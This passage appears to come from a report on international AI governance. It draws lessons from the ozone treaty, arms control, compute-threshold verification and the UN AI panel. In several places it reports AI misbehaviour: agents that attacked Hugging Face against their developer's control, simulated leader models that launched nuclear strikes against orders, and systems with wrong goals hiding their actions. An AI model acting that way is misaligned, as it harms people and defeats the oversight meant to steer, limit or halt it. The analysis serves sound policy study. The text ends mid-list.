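Before treaty members set a deadline for ending use of a chemical, a technical panel tells them which of its uses have workable alternatives. Many of the panel's experts work in the affected industries. Barrett (2009) argues in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that this process also encourages invention. A company that finds a substitute can expect treaty members to phase out the old chemical, which creates a market for the new one. Industry experts may protect their employers, but a rival with a substitute to sell has good reason to contradict them.

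India was planning to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join the treaty, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 richer countries agreed to finance a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs of meeting their limits. They offered $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which both had done by mid-1992. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years.

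Treaty members report their production and trade every year and license imports and exports. If a country misses a target, the others usually offer help before they threaten it. Russia could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline, so the other members restricted its CFC exports and donors paid it to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000.

### Why staying out became expensive

A country outside the treaty could have made money by taking over production that members gave up, which economists call leakage. The protocol countered this by banning trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban if it met the limits anyway and reported its data. A member also counted as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it had not accepted, so refusing a new amendment could also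 lead to a trade ban.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that the trade ban changed governments' incentives. An invented example, simplified from a version of his model in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021), shows how. Each of 11 countries decides whether to cut CFCs. Cutting costs a country $6 billion and brings every country, including itself, $2 billion in health benefits. If all 11 cut, each spends $6 billion and gets $22 billion in benefits. But a country gets back only $2 billion of the $6 billion it spends on its own cut, which leaves it $4 billion worse off whatever the others do, so without a trade ban no country cuts.

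Now suppose that members are banned from trading with non-members, and that a country's trade with each of the others is worth $1 billion. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Other countries in the treaty | Net cost of own cut | Trade lost by joining | Trade lost by staying out | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | −14 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
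| 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The tipping point is seven other members. Above that, staying out costs a country more than joining, and each new member raises the cost of staying out. The fund lowers the tipping point for poorer countries. If it pays a country's full $6 billion, that country gains from joining once five others have joined.

The ban gives the first countries no reason to join, because joining alone is the worst option in the table. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that linking trade to a shared benefit produces at best a coordination game, in which every country could still stay out. The protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This threshold was fairly easy to reach because a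 few rich economies used most of the CFCs.

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so non-members may doubt that members will go through with it. Barrett thinks this threat was credible because members worried about production moving to non-members and would have wanted the ban anyway. Members never had to impose it, which makes the threat's effect hard to measure. Countries also joined because of the fund, diplomatic pressure and the growing scientific evidence. Taiwan is probably the best test of the threat. It could not join or receive money from the fund, because the United Nations does not treat it as a state, but it still met the treaty's limits to protect its exports.

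Trade restrictions work best for a narrow group of products. Negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs, but experts advised that this was impractical, since a circuit board cleaned with a CFC looks like any other. The problem is much worse for greenhouse gases, because making almost anything emits them. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy there. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable threat, and by 2006 Canada's emissions were 28% above its target. AI chips or services might be a narrow enough group of products for access to them to serve as a similar inducement.

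### DuPont and the substitutes

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if good evidence showed CFCs endangered health, but it spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was too weak. It also looked for substitutes, then largely abandoned the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked expensive.

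In 1986, DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. But in early March 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

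European officials suspected that DuPont already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to create demand for them. *There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) also attributes the company's position largely to commercial strategy. CFCs were an old product with many producers and provided only about 2% of DuPont's sales. Substitutes would be harder to make and would sell for several times the price, so a large company with good chemists could expect to do well. International rules would also stop foreign competitors from undercutting DuPont with cheap CFCs. But the timing of DuPont's 1988 decision suggests that evidence mattered too, since the commercial case had not changed in three weeks.

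The treaty succeeded partly because some substitutes already existed. Spray cans could use other gases, many air conditioners already used a less harmful chemical, and chemists knew which compounds might replace CFCs in refrigerators. Governments would probably not have agreed even to a 50% cut without those options.

However, in 1987 nobody was selling HFC-134a, which became the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Companies had not finished testing its toxicity or developing lubricants that worked with it. Electronics firms had no general replacement for the CFC they used as a cleaner. Several later switched to water-based cleaning or changed their soldering so that boards did not need cleaning. DuPont's history is good evidence that regulation mattered, because the company dropped its research when it expected no limits and resumed it when it expected them.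 The protocol seems to have pushed companies to turn known possibilities into products. This is not evidence that a treaty can produce a substitute when nobody knows where to look for one.

The new chemicals, HFCs, do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, almost three decades after the original treaty had helped to create the market for HFCs, members agreed in Kigali to reduce them as well. This should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to WMO, the UN's meteorological agency.

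### Is the ozone layer recovering?

CFCs stay in the air for decades, so ozone takes decades to recover after production stops. The amount of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. American researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

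The size of the ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. Unusually strong polar winds explain most of the difference. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and NASA's Paul Newman estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

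The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use up in making other products, because negotiators expected only about 0.5% to escape and thought the practice would decline. According to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

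### The illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Countries were declaring almost no production, so somebody was probably making it illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

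In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. Chinese authorities inspected factories and tightened enforcement, but reported finding only small amounts. By 2019 world emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase.

Independent monitoring caught a violation that the official reports had missed. National reports can omit illegal activity, as Iraq's nuclear declarations did, but air samples contain illegal emissions along with legal ones. The violators still operated for about six years before scientists published their results, and nobody could locate the source of much of the remaining increase because too few monitoring stations were close enough to trace it.

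Those gaps remain. Another gas, HFC-23, is more abundant in the atmosphere than countries' reports imply. At their November 2026 meeting, members asked for more research and encouraged one another to share HFC-23 data voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. Two months earlier, WMO had warned that it was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery (Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026)).

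### Why ozone was an easier problem

CFCs had little military value, so a government that gave them up did not have to fear that a rival would use them to defeat it. Inspectors did not need to see its military secrets either. Armed forces did use related chemicals, called halons, to put out fires in aircraft and tanks, but they could rely on stored supplies while they looked for alternatives.

Cheating also left evidence in the air, which anyone could sample without the violator's permission. AI development is much harder to observe, as the blogger act65 notes in *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025).

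Replacing CFCs was also cheap. People wanted cold food and clean circuit boards and did not care which chemical provided them, so DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers. A laboratory that agreed not to build AGI could still sell less capable models, but it would give up the capability its investors are paying for.

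## When cooperation has worked, and whether AI meets the conditions

Governments agreed to give up CFCs because replacements were cheap and anyone could sample the air for signs of cheating. Weapons are rarely so easy to limit. Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why most countries arm themselves without any agreed limits. An arms race is expensive for both sides and often leaves the balance of power about where it was, so both should prefer a deal that keeps that balance for less money.

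The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman argue that governments rarely do this because inspectors would see too much.

### Inspectors can see too little or too much

An agreement has to let inspectors see enough that they would probably catch cheating, but not so much that their own government could use the information to attack the inspected country or build better weapons against it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. No deal is possible if one side needs more access than the other can safely allow.

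Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. In a simplified version that ignores the lower value of future gains, a government keeps its promise if

[*q* + *t* × (1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *k*

Here *q* is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and *t* is the chance that monitors notice work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out. *G* is what the cheat would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the secret work.

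Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success each year, monitors need at least a 22% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need about a 63% chance of noticing it. Weapons that a country can develop quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

How much a state would gain by cheating also matters. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power less. A complete ban, like the one on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, makes cheating easier to recognise but also more rewarding.

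Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces for fear of revealing their weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. But the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

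The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But there are only three settings, and the researchers chose them, so they are better evidence that the trade-off can prevent agreements than that it usually does.

### Telling military from civilian uses

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who proposed the "AI cartel" described earlier, have studied which technologies make this trade-off worse. They classified 24 technologies by two criteria. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply armed forces and the economy have integrated the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see.

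| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, aircraft and tanks: some limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with close inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft from 1970: hardly any limits |

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

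Spacecraft became harder to classify over the same period. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. They signed a missile agreement in 1979 while the satellite talks were stalled, so hostility alone cannot explain why the satellite talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst group, with cyber weapons and drones. They expect limits on military AI to fail, and suggest that governments agree on rules for behaviour that others can observe. However, their 24 technologies are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only improve weapons, such as microprocessors, and much of AI is closer to those. Their prediction is convincing for software, which an army can copy from a civilian product without anyone noticing, but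 less convincing for very large training runs, which need buildings full of specialised chips.

### What has a precedent?

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) separates whether a limit on a weapon is desirable from whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how governments weigh the weapon's military value against the horror or danger it causes. Feasibility depends on whether they can define the limit clearly, comply with it, check that others comply and include every country that matters. In 1969, for example, Britain thought a ban on germ weapons was highly desirable but did not think anyone could verify it.

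Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, sort the arrangements governments have used by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply to developing a technology, spreading it or using it. For powerful military technologies, they find a strong precedent for only one multilateral form, which they call "NPT+". Under NPT+, a few states keep the technology, prevent others from getting it, agree on norms for its use and share some of the civilian benefits.

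There appears to be no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Britain and the United States had nuclear weapons when they gave up germ weapons, and the superpowers kept their long-range missiles when they destroyed their intermediate-range ones. The 1972 limits on missile defences are a possible exception, although the defences of the time worked badly.

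Judging by this history, the United States and China seem more likely to agree to keep dangerous AI from everyone else than to agree to stop developing it themselves. The first kind of agreement would leave most of the world out of the decision and do little about the race between the two countries. The lack of a precedent for the second kind does not prove it impossible, since the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles had no precedent either.

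### Six conditions

These theories and the four historical cases suggest six conditions that make cooperation easier.

| Condition | Nuclear (NPT) | Biological (BWC) | Chemical (CWC) | Ozone (Montreal Protocol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Yes: both superpowers feared new nuclear states | Partly: Soviet leaders still wanted the weapons | Yes, especially after Iraq's gas attacks | Yes, and growing as evidence improved |
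| Low cost of giving up | For countries with strong allies | For Britain and the United States | Mostly, by 1990 | Yes, once substitutes were available |
| Detectable cheating | At declared sites | Hardly | For declared stocks and plants | Yes, in air samples, but slowly |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | No, but industry helped | Yes |
| Inducements to join | Civilian technology and neighbours' promises | Few | Access to trade | Money and access to trade |
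| Enough time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Result* | *Nine nuclear-armed states* | *A huge secret Soviet programme* | *Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated* | *Almost complete phase-out* |

Ozone comes closest to meeting all six conditions and is the clearest success. The biological treaty meets the fewest and had the largest known violation. This pattern is limited evidence that the conditions matter. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the four cases cover at most four of them. The conditions were also drawn partly from these same cases, so some fit is to be expected.

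These cases are famous largely because each produced a treaty with nearly worldwide membership. A fairer sample would include the missile freeze of 1964, the satellite talks and the failure to limit armies between the wars, as well as successes that people often forget. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that experts rely too heavily on the American-Russian experience, and that a wider range of cases includes agreements made when relations were tense. The conditions are more useful for finding obstacles than for predicting whether governments will agree.

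### Do governments fear AI enough to limit it?

Rivals plausibly share some fears about AI. Leaders and employees of the main American laboratories have asked for a way to slow down, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer can lose control of its own agents. Armed forces have similar reasons for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one study, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a second, with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation in the first study, and no army works like a simulation, but commanders still have reason to avoid weapons that might disobey them.

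AI, however, has had no event like Hiroshima to demonstrate its danger. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and many officials worry more about falling behind. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like. Rivals seem to agree more about accidents than about the danger of racing. That may be enough for an agreement to share warnings, but probably not for a limit on development.

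AI most clearly fails the condition that countries can give up a technology without losing much. Governments expect AI to strengthen both their armies and their economies, and nothing else offers the same benefits. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as an example of military need overriding restraint, since both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries already at war have the least reason to hold back, so the example is weak evidence of what rivals might accept in peacetime.

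Governments would give up much less under a narrow limit. They could restrict only systems far beyond existing models and leave specialised scientific tools alone, or they could keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a government may prefer limits while it does not know who will win a race, and lose interest as it pulls ahead. If so, it is better to negotiate now, while American and Chinese models are months apart, than it would be if the gap grew to several years.

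### Suppliers, inducements and time

The concentrated supply of advanced chips is the condition that most favors cooperation on AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that AI's physical equipment may therefore be easier to regulate than past technologies such as nuclear weapons. However, training also requires algorithms and data, which people can copy, share or steal. China is developing its own chips, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A few suppliers can control who trains the largest models, but they can't control who runs a finished one.

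Inducements are promising for countries without leading laboratories. A treaty could offer them chips, or access to models that stay on the supplier's servers. Hatz's review includes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which members regulate their own laboratories, share the benefits of AI and jointly restrict chip sales to non-members. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined a fund with a trade ban.

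China would be harder to win over this way. Beijing's delay of H200 imports suggests that it values independence more than immediate access, and it has good reason to doubt a supplier that could cut it off later. The United States already has the chips and the models, so the main thing others can offer it is restraint by China.

If AGI arrives within a few years, there is little time to negotiate an agreement. The NPT took ten years from Ireland's first proposal to signature, and the CWC took more than twenty years of talks. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may change substantially during a single negotiation.

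Governments have reached some agreements much faster. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks. They had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s. They could not agree on how to inspect underground tests, so they saved time by leaving those out. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network. Governments cannot choose when such opportunities arise, but they can do the technical work beforehand.

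### How to check a limit on AI training

Suppose governments required approval for training runs above a certain number of operations. Inspectors would need to know who has large numbers of chips, where the chips are and what they are computing.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each new chip | Misses smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Where the large data centres are | Cannot tell training from serving customers |
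| Inspections | Whether chips and records match a declaration | May expose models and customers' data |
| On-chip reporting | Where a chip is and what it is doing | The owner may tamper with it |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Needs people who can speak safely |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a registry in which makers record every advanced chip at the factory, sellers check their customers' identities, and owners report where the chips go. Inspectors could then ask to see a random sample. If a company had secretly moved 1,000 of its 10,000 registered chips, a check of 30 would find at least one missing about 96% of the time. The registry would not cover chips already outside the system, including those smuggled into China.

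Large data centres are hard to hide because of the power they use. A cluster of 25,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 needs roughly 37 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling system and its power lines. But a company that serves millions of users also needs a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have to look inside or rely on information from the chips themselves to find out what a data centre is being used for.

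The simplest form of on-chip reporting is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but it can't always show which country the chip is in. A stricter system would make a chip stop after a set amount of work and wait for a new licence code.

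Checking what a chip computes is more difficult. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors collect snapshots from a random sample of chips.
4. They repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record really produces those snapshots.

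Inspectors could detect an undeclared run without watching every calculation. They would need chips whose snapshots the owner cannot fake, and a secure place to repeat the work without being able to steal the model.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and a large project employs many people who might report it. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ programme, and inspectors uncovered much of Iraq's only after Saddam's son-in-law fled in 1995. Governments cannot rely on such luck, though, and an engineer takes a much greater risk by talking in a dictatorship than in California.

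In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND identify six largely independent approaches to verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three that rely on people. They think these could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who strongly support a pause, also accept that some of their proposed changes to chips are not ready.

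Using several methods together would make violations easier to catch. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time. The chance would be lower if one trick could defeat several methods at once. For example, a secret data centre with smuggled chips would escape the registry, routine inspections and on-chip reporting.

Even with perfect accounting, inspectors would know how much computing a developer had used, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with missile inspections, where inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers can partly explain what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

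The trade-off between transparency and security is severe for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that counting explosives does not make them less useful, whereas a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an enemy knows about it. An inspector with access to a model's weights could help to steal them, and an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Devices that report only whether a developer has broken a rule would reduce the risk of theft. They would do little to keep the locations of data centres secret, although satellites have probably found the largest ones already.

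Governments must also be willing to act on the violations they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. For example, the United States waited five years after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile before it left the treaty. But leaving also ended the limits on American missiles and any hope of restoring inspections, so the delay was not necessarily a mistake.

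### Why fixed compute thresholds wear out

Lawmakers often use the computing power spent on training as a rough measure of a model's capability, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then 25,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Now suppose better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year. The table shows what a developer would need to reach the same capability in the same time.

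| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 25,000 | 37 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8,300 | 12 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,800 | 4 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 930 | 1.4 megawatts |

After three years, a developer could use less than 4% of the computing power that triggers the rule to build the model that originally worried lawmakers. The project would need little more than the roughly 750 chips that American export rules now treat as a significant amount for one Chinese customer, and it would be much harder to see from space. If inspectors watched only sites with at least 5,000 chips, the training run could escape them after about 18 months, or sooner with faster chips.

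The rate of improvement is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months. After three years, a developer would still need about 4,200 chips at the slow end of that range, but only about 170 at the fast end. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, which is not the same as how dangerous they are. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which does not count as training.

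A fixed threshold would still slow progress if governments used it as a ceiling. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the computing power used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to about 13-fold growth a year. Developers who had reached the ceiling would have only the efficiency gain left. The ceiling would therefore delay a particular dangerous capability but not prevent it.

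Governments would have to lower the threshold by about two-thirds every year to keep that capability out of reach. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever tests show that a model has matched earlier ones with less computing power. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without a new treaty. But each reduction would bring in more companies and universities, most of them harmless, so inspectors would have to visit more sites, including smaller ones. At some point the inspections would cost too much or intrude on too many people, and governments would need another way to limit the danger.

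### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Many proposals for controlling AI draw on the example of nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and found that critics of the comparison point mainly to differences between the two technologies. AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first bombs. Software is also much harder to detect than a uranium plant.

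Some of these differences make cooperation easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that governments can fine companies and take them to court, which they cannot easily do to one another. A company also has less right than an army to keep inspectors out. This advantage may not last, because a government that comes to see AI as decisive may take over its development.

Hatz replies to the critics that researchers can learn from a comparison even when the two technologies differ. Knowing that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI is useful, and the failed plan of 1946 at least shows that governments have seriously discussed giving a dangerous technology to an international body. Her review also covers Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with rivals. Sharing complex methods required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each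 side risked revealing sensitive information. Methods for controlling advanced AI are likely to be complex too, so sharing them may also be difficult.

The nuclear analogy is most misleading when it treats chips as the uranium of AI. The two are similar in that inspectors can measure both, and both come from a small number of factories that are hard to build. But physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use the same 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its measure year after year, whereas better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

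## The United Nations AI panel and dialogue

The United Nations has so far created a panel of 40 scientists who report each year on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and an annual meeting where governments discuss AI policy. Neither can set rules, visit a laboratory or punish anyone, and no international body inspects AI developers. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to consider a stronger institution that could help check whether developers meet common standards. The United States opposes this kind of global regulation. China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but it has not signed the leaders' appeal.

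### From the Global Digital Compact to the panel

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on technology that promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They took another 11 months to agree how these would work. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. It passed without a vote, according to the Assembly's records, so the United States did not formally oppose it at that stage.

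The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise existing research in an annual report, with shorter briefs when the panel sees a need. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups for up to two days a year. Its two co-chairs then write a non-binding summary.

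Neither body may address military AI. This exclusion probably made agreement easier, much as leaving out underground explosions did for the 1963 test ban. But it is an awkward limit because the civilian and military uses of AI overlap so much. For example, a model that can break into a company's computers interests armies as well as criminals.

### Who sits on the panel

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and must disclose conflicts of interest. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

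No country may have more than two members on the panel. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and 34 other countries have one. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters but 10% of the seats. This distribution of seats suits a body meant to represent everyone who will live with AI, though it may leave the panel short of people who have recently trained a frontier model. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, so they bring some expertise but have an obvious conflict of interest.

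When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

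### The preliminary report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. It found that AI was improving faster than scientists could measure it or governments could regulate it. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. No reliable methods existed for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Ressa summarised the findings as "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

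Specialists knew most of this already. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries support and which covers many of the same risks. The UN panel pays more attention to countries that use AI without building it. For example, models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss a scam that uses East African mobile payments. The effects on jobs also differ between countries, so a government that relied only on American studies might prepare for the wrong problem. Employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

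The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol faced the same dilemma and decided to act before the evidence was clear. The panel's mandate does not let it recommend doing the same. The report's estimate that five AI companies had combined revenue of about $73 billion a year was soon out of date, because by November Anthropic alone was earning at a higher rate.

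Governments had five days to read it before the first Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The meeting had no power to adopt commitments. The first attempt at an agreed text is due around the time of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting must seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance.

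### The brief on loss of control

The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer rely on being able to steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. According to Bengio, this requires three things at once: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. He said that all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

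The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes this from ordinary failure. A system that answers wrongly because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one with the wrong goal may get worse, because better planning helps it reach that goal and hide what it is doing.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a summary of a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, makes a good argument for international cooperation. AI failures cross borders, and no company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. Airlines dealt with a similar problem by sharing accident reports. But the brief makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

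The panel relied on the two companies' own disclosures, METR's investigation and published research, and could not demand anything further. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one well-documented attack and some related research. The press release also gives a plainer and less alarming immediate lesson, that basic cybersecurity was neglected, and the two readings are compatible.

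No government appears to have changed a law or policy because of either document. This is not surprising after a few months, and such influence is hard to trace. Several governments responded to the attack itself, but they would have known about it without the panel.

### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

On the day the brief came out, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their own appeal. Many news reports said 22 countries had signed it, but *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

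The appeal makes three requests:

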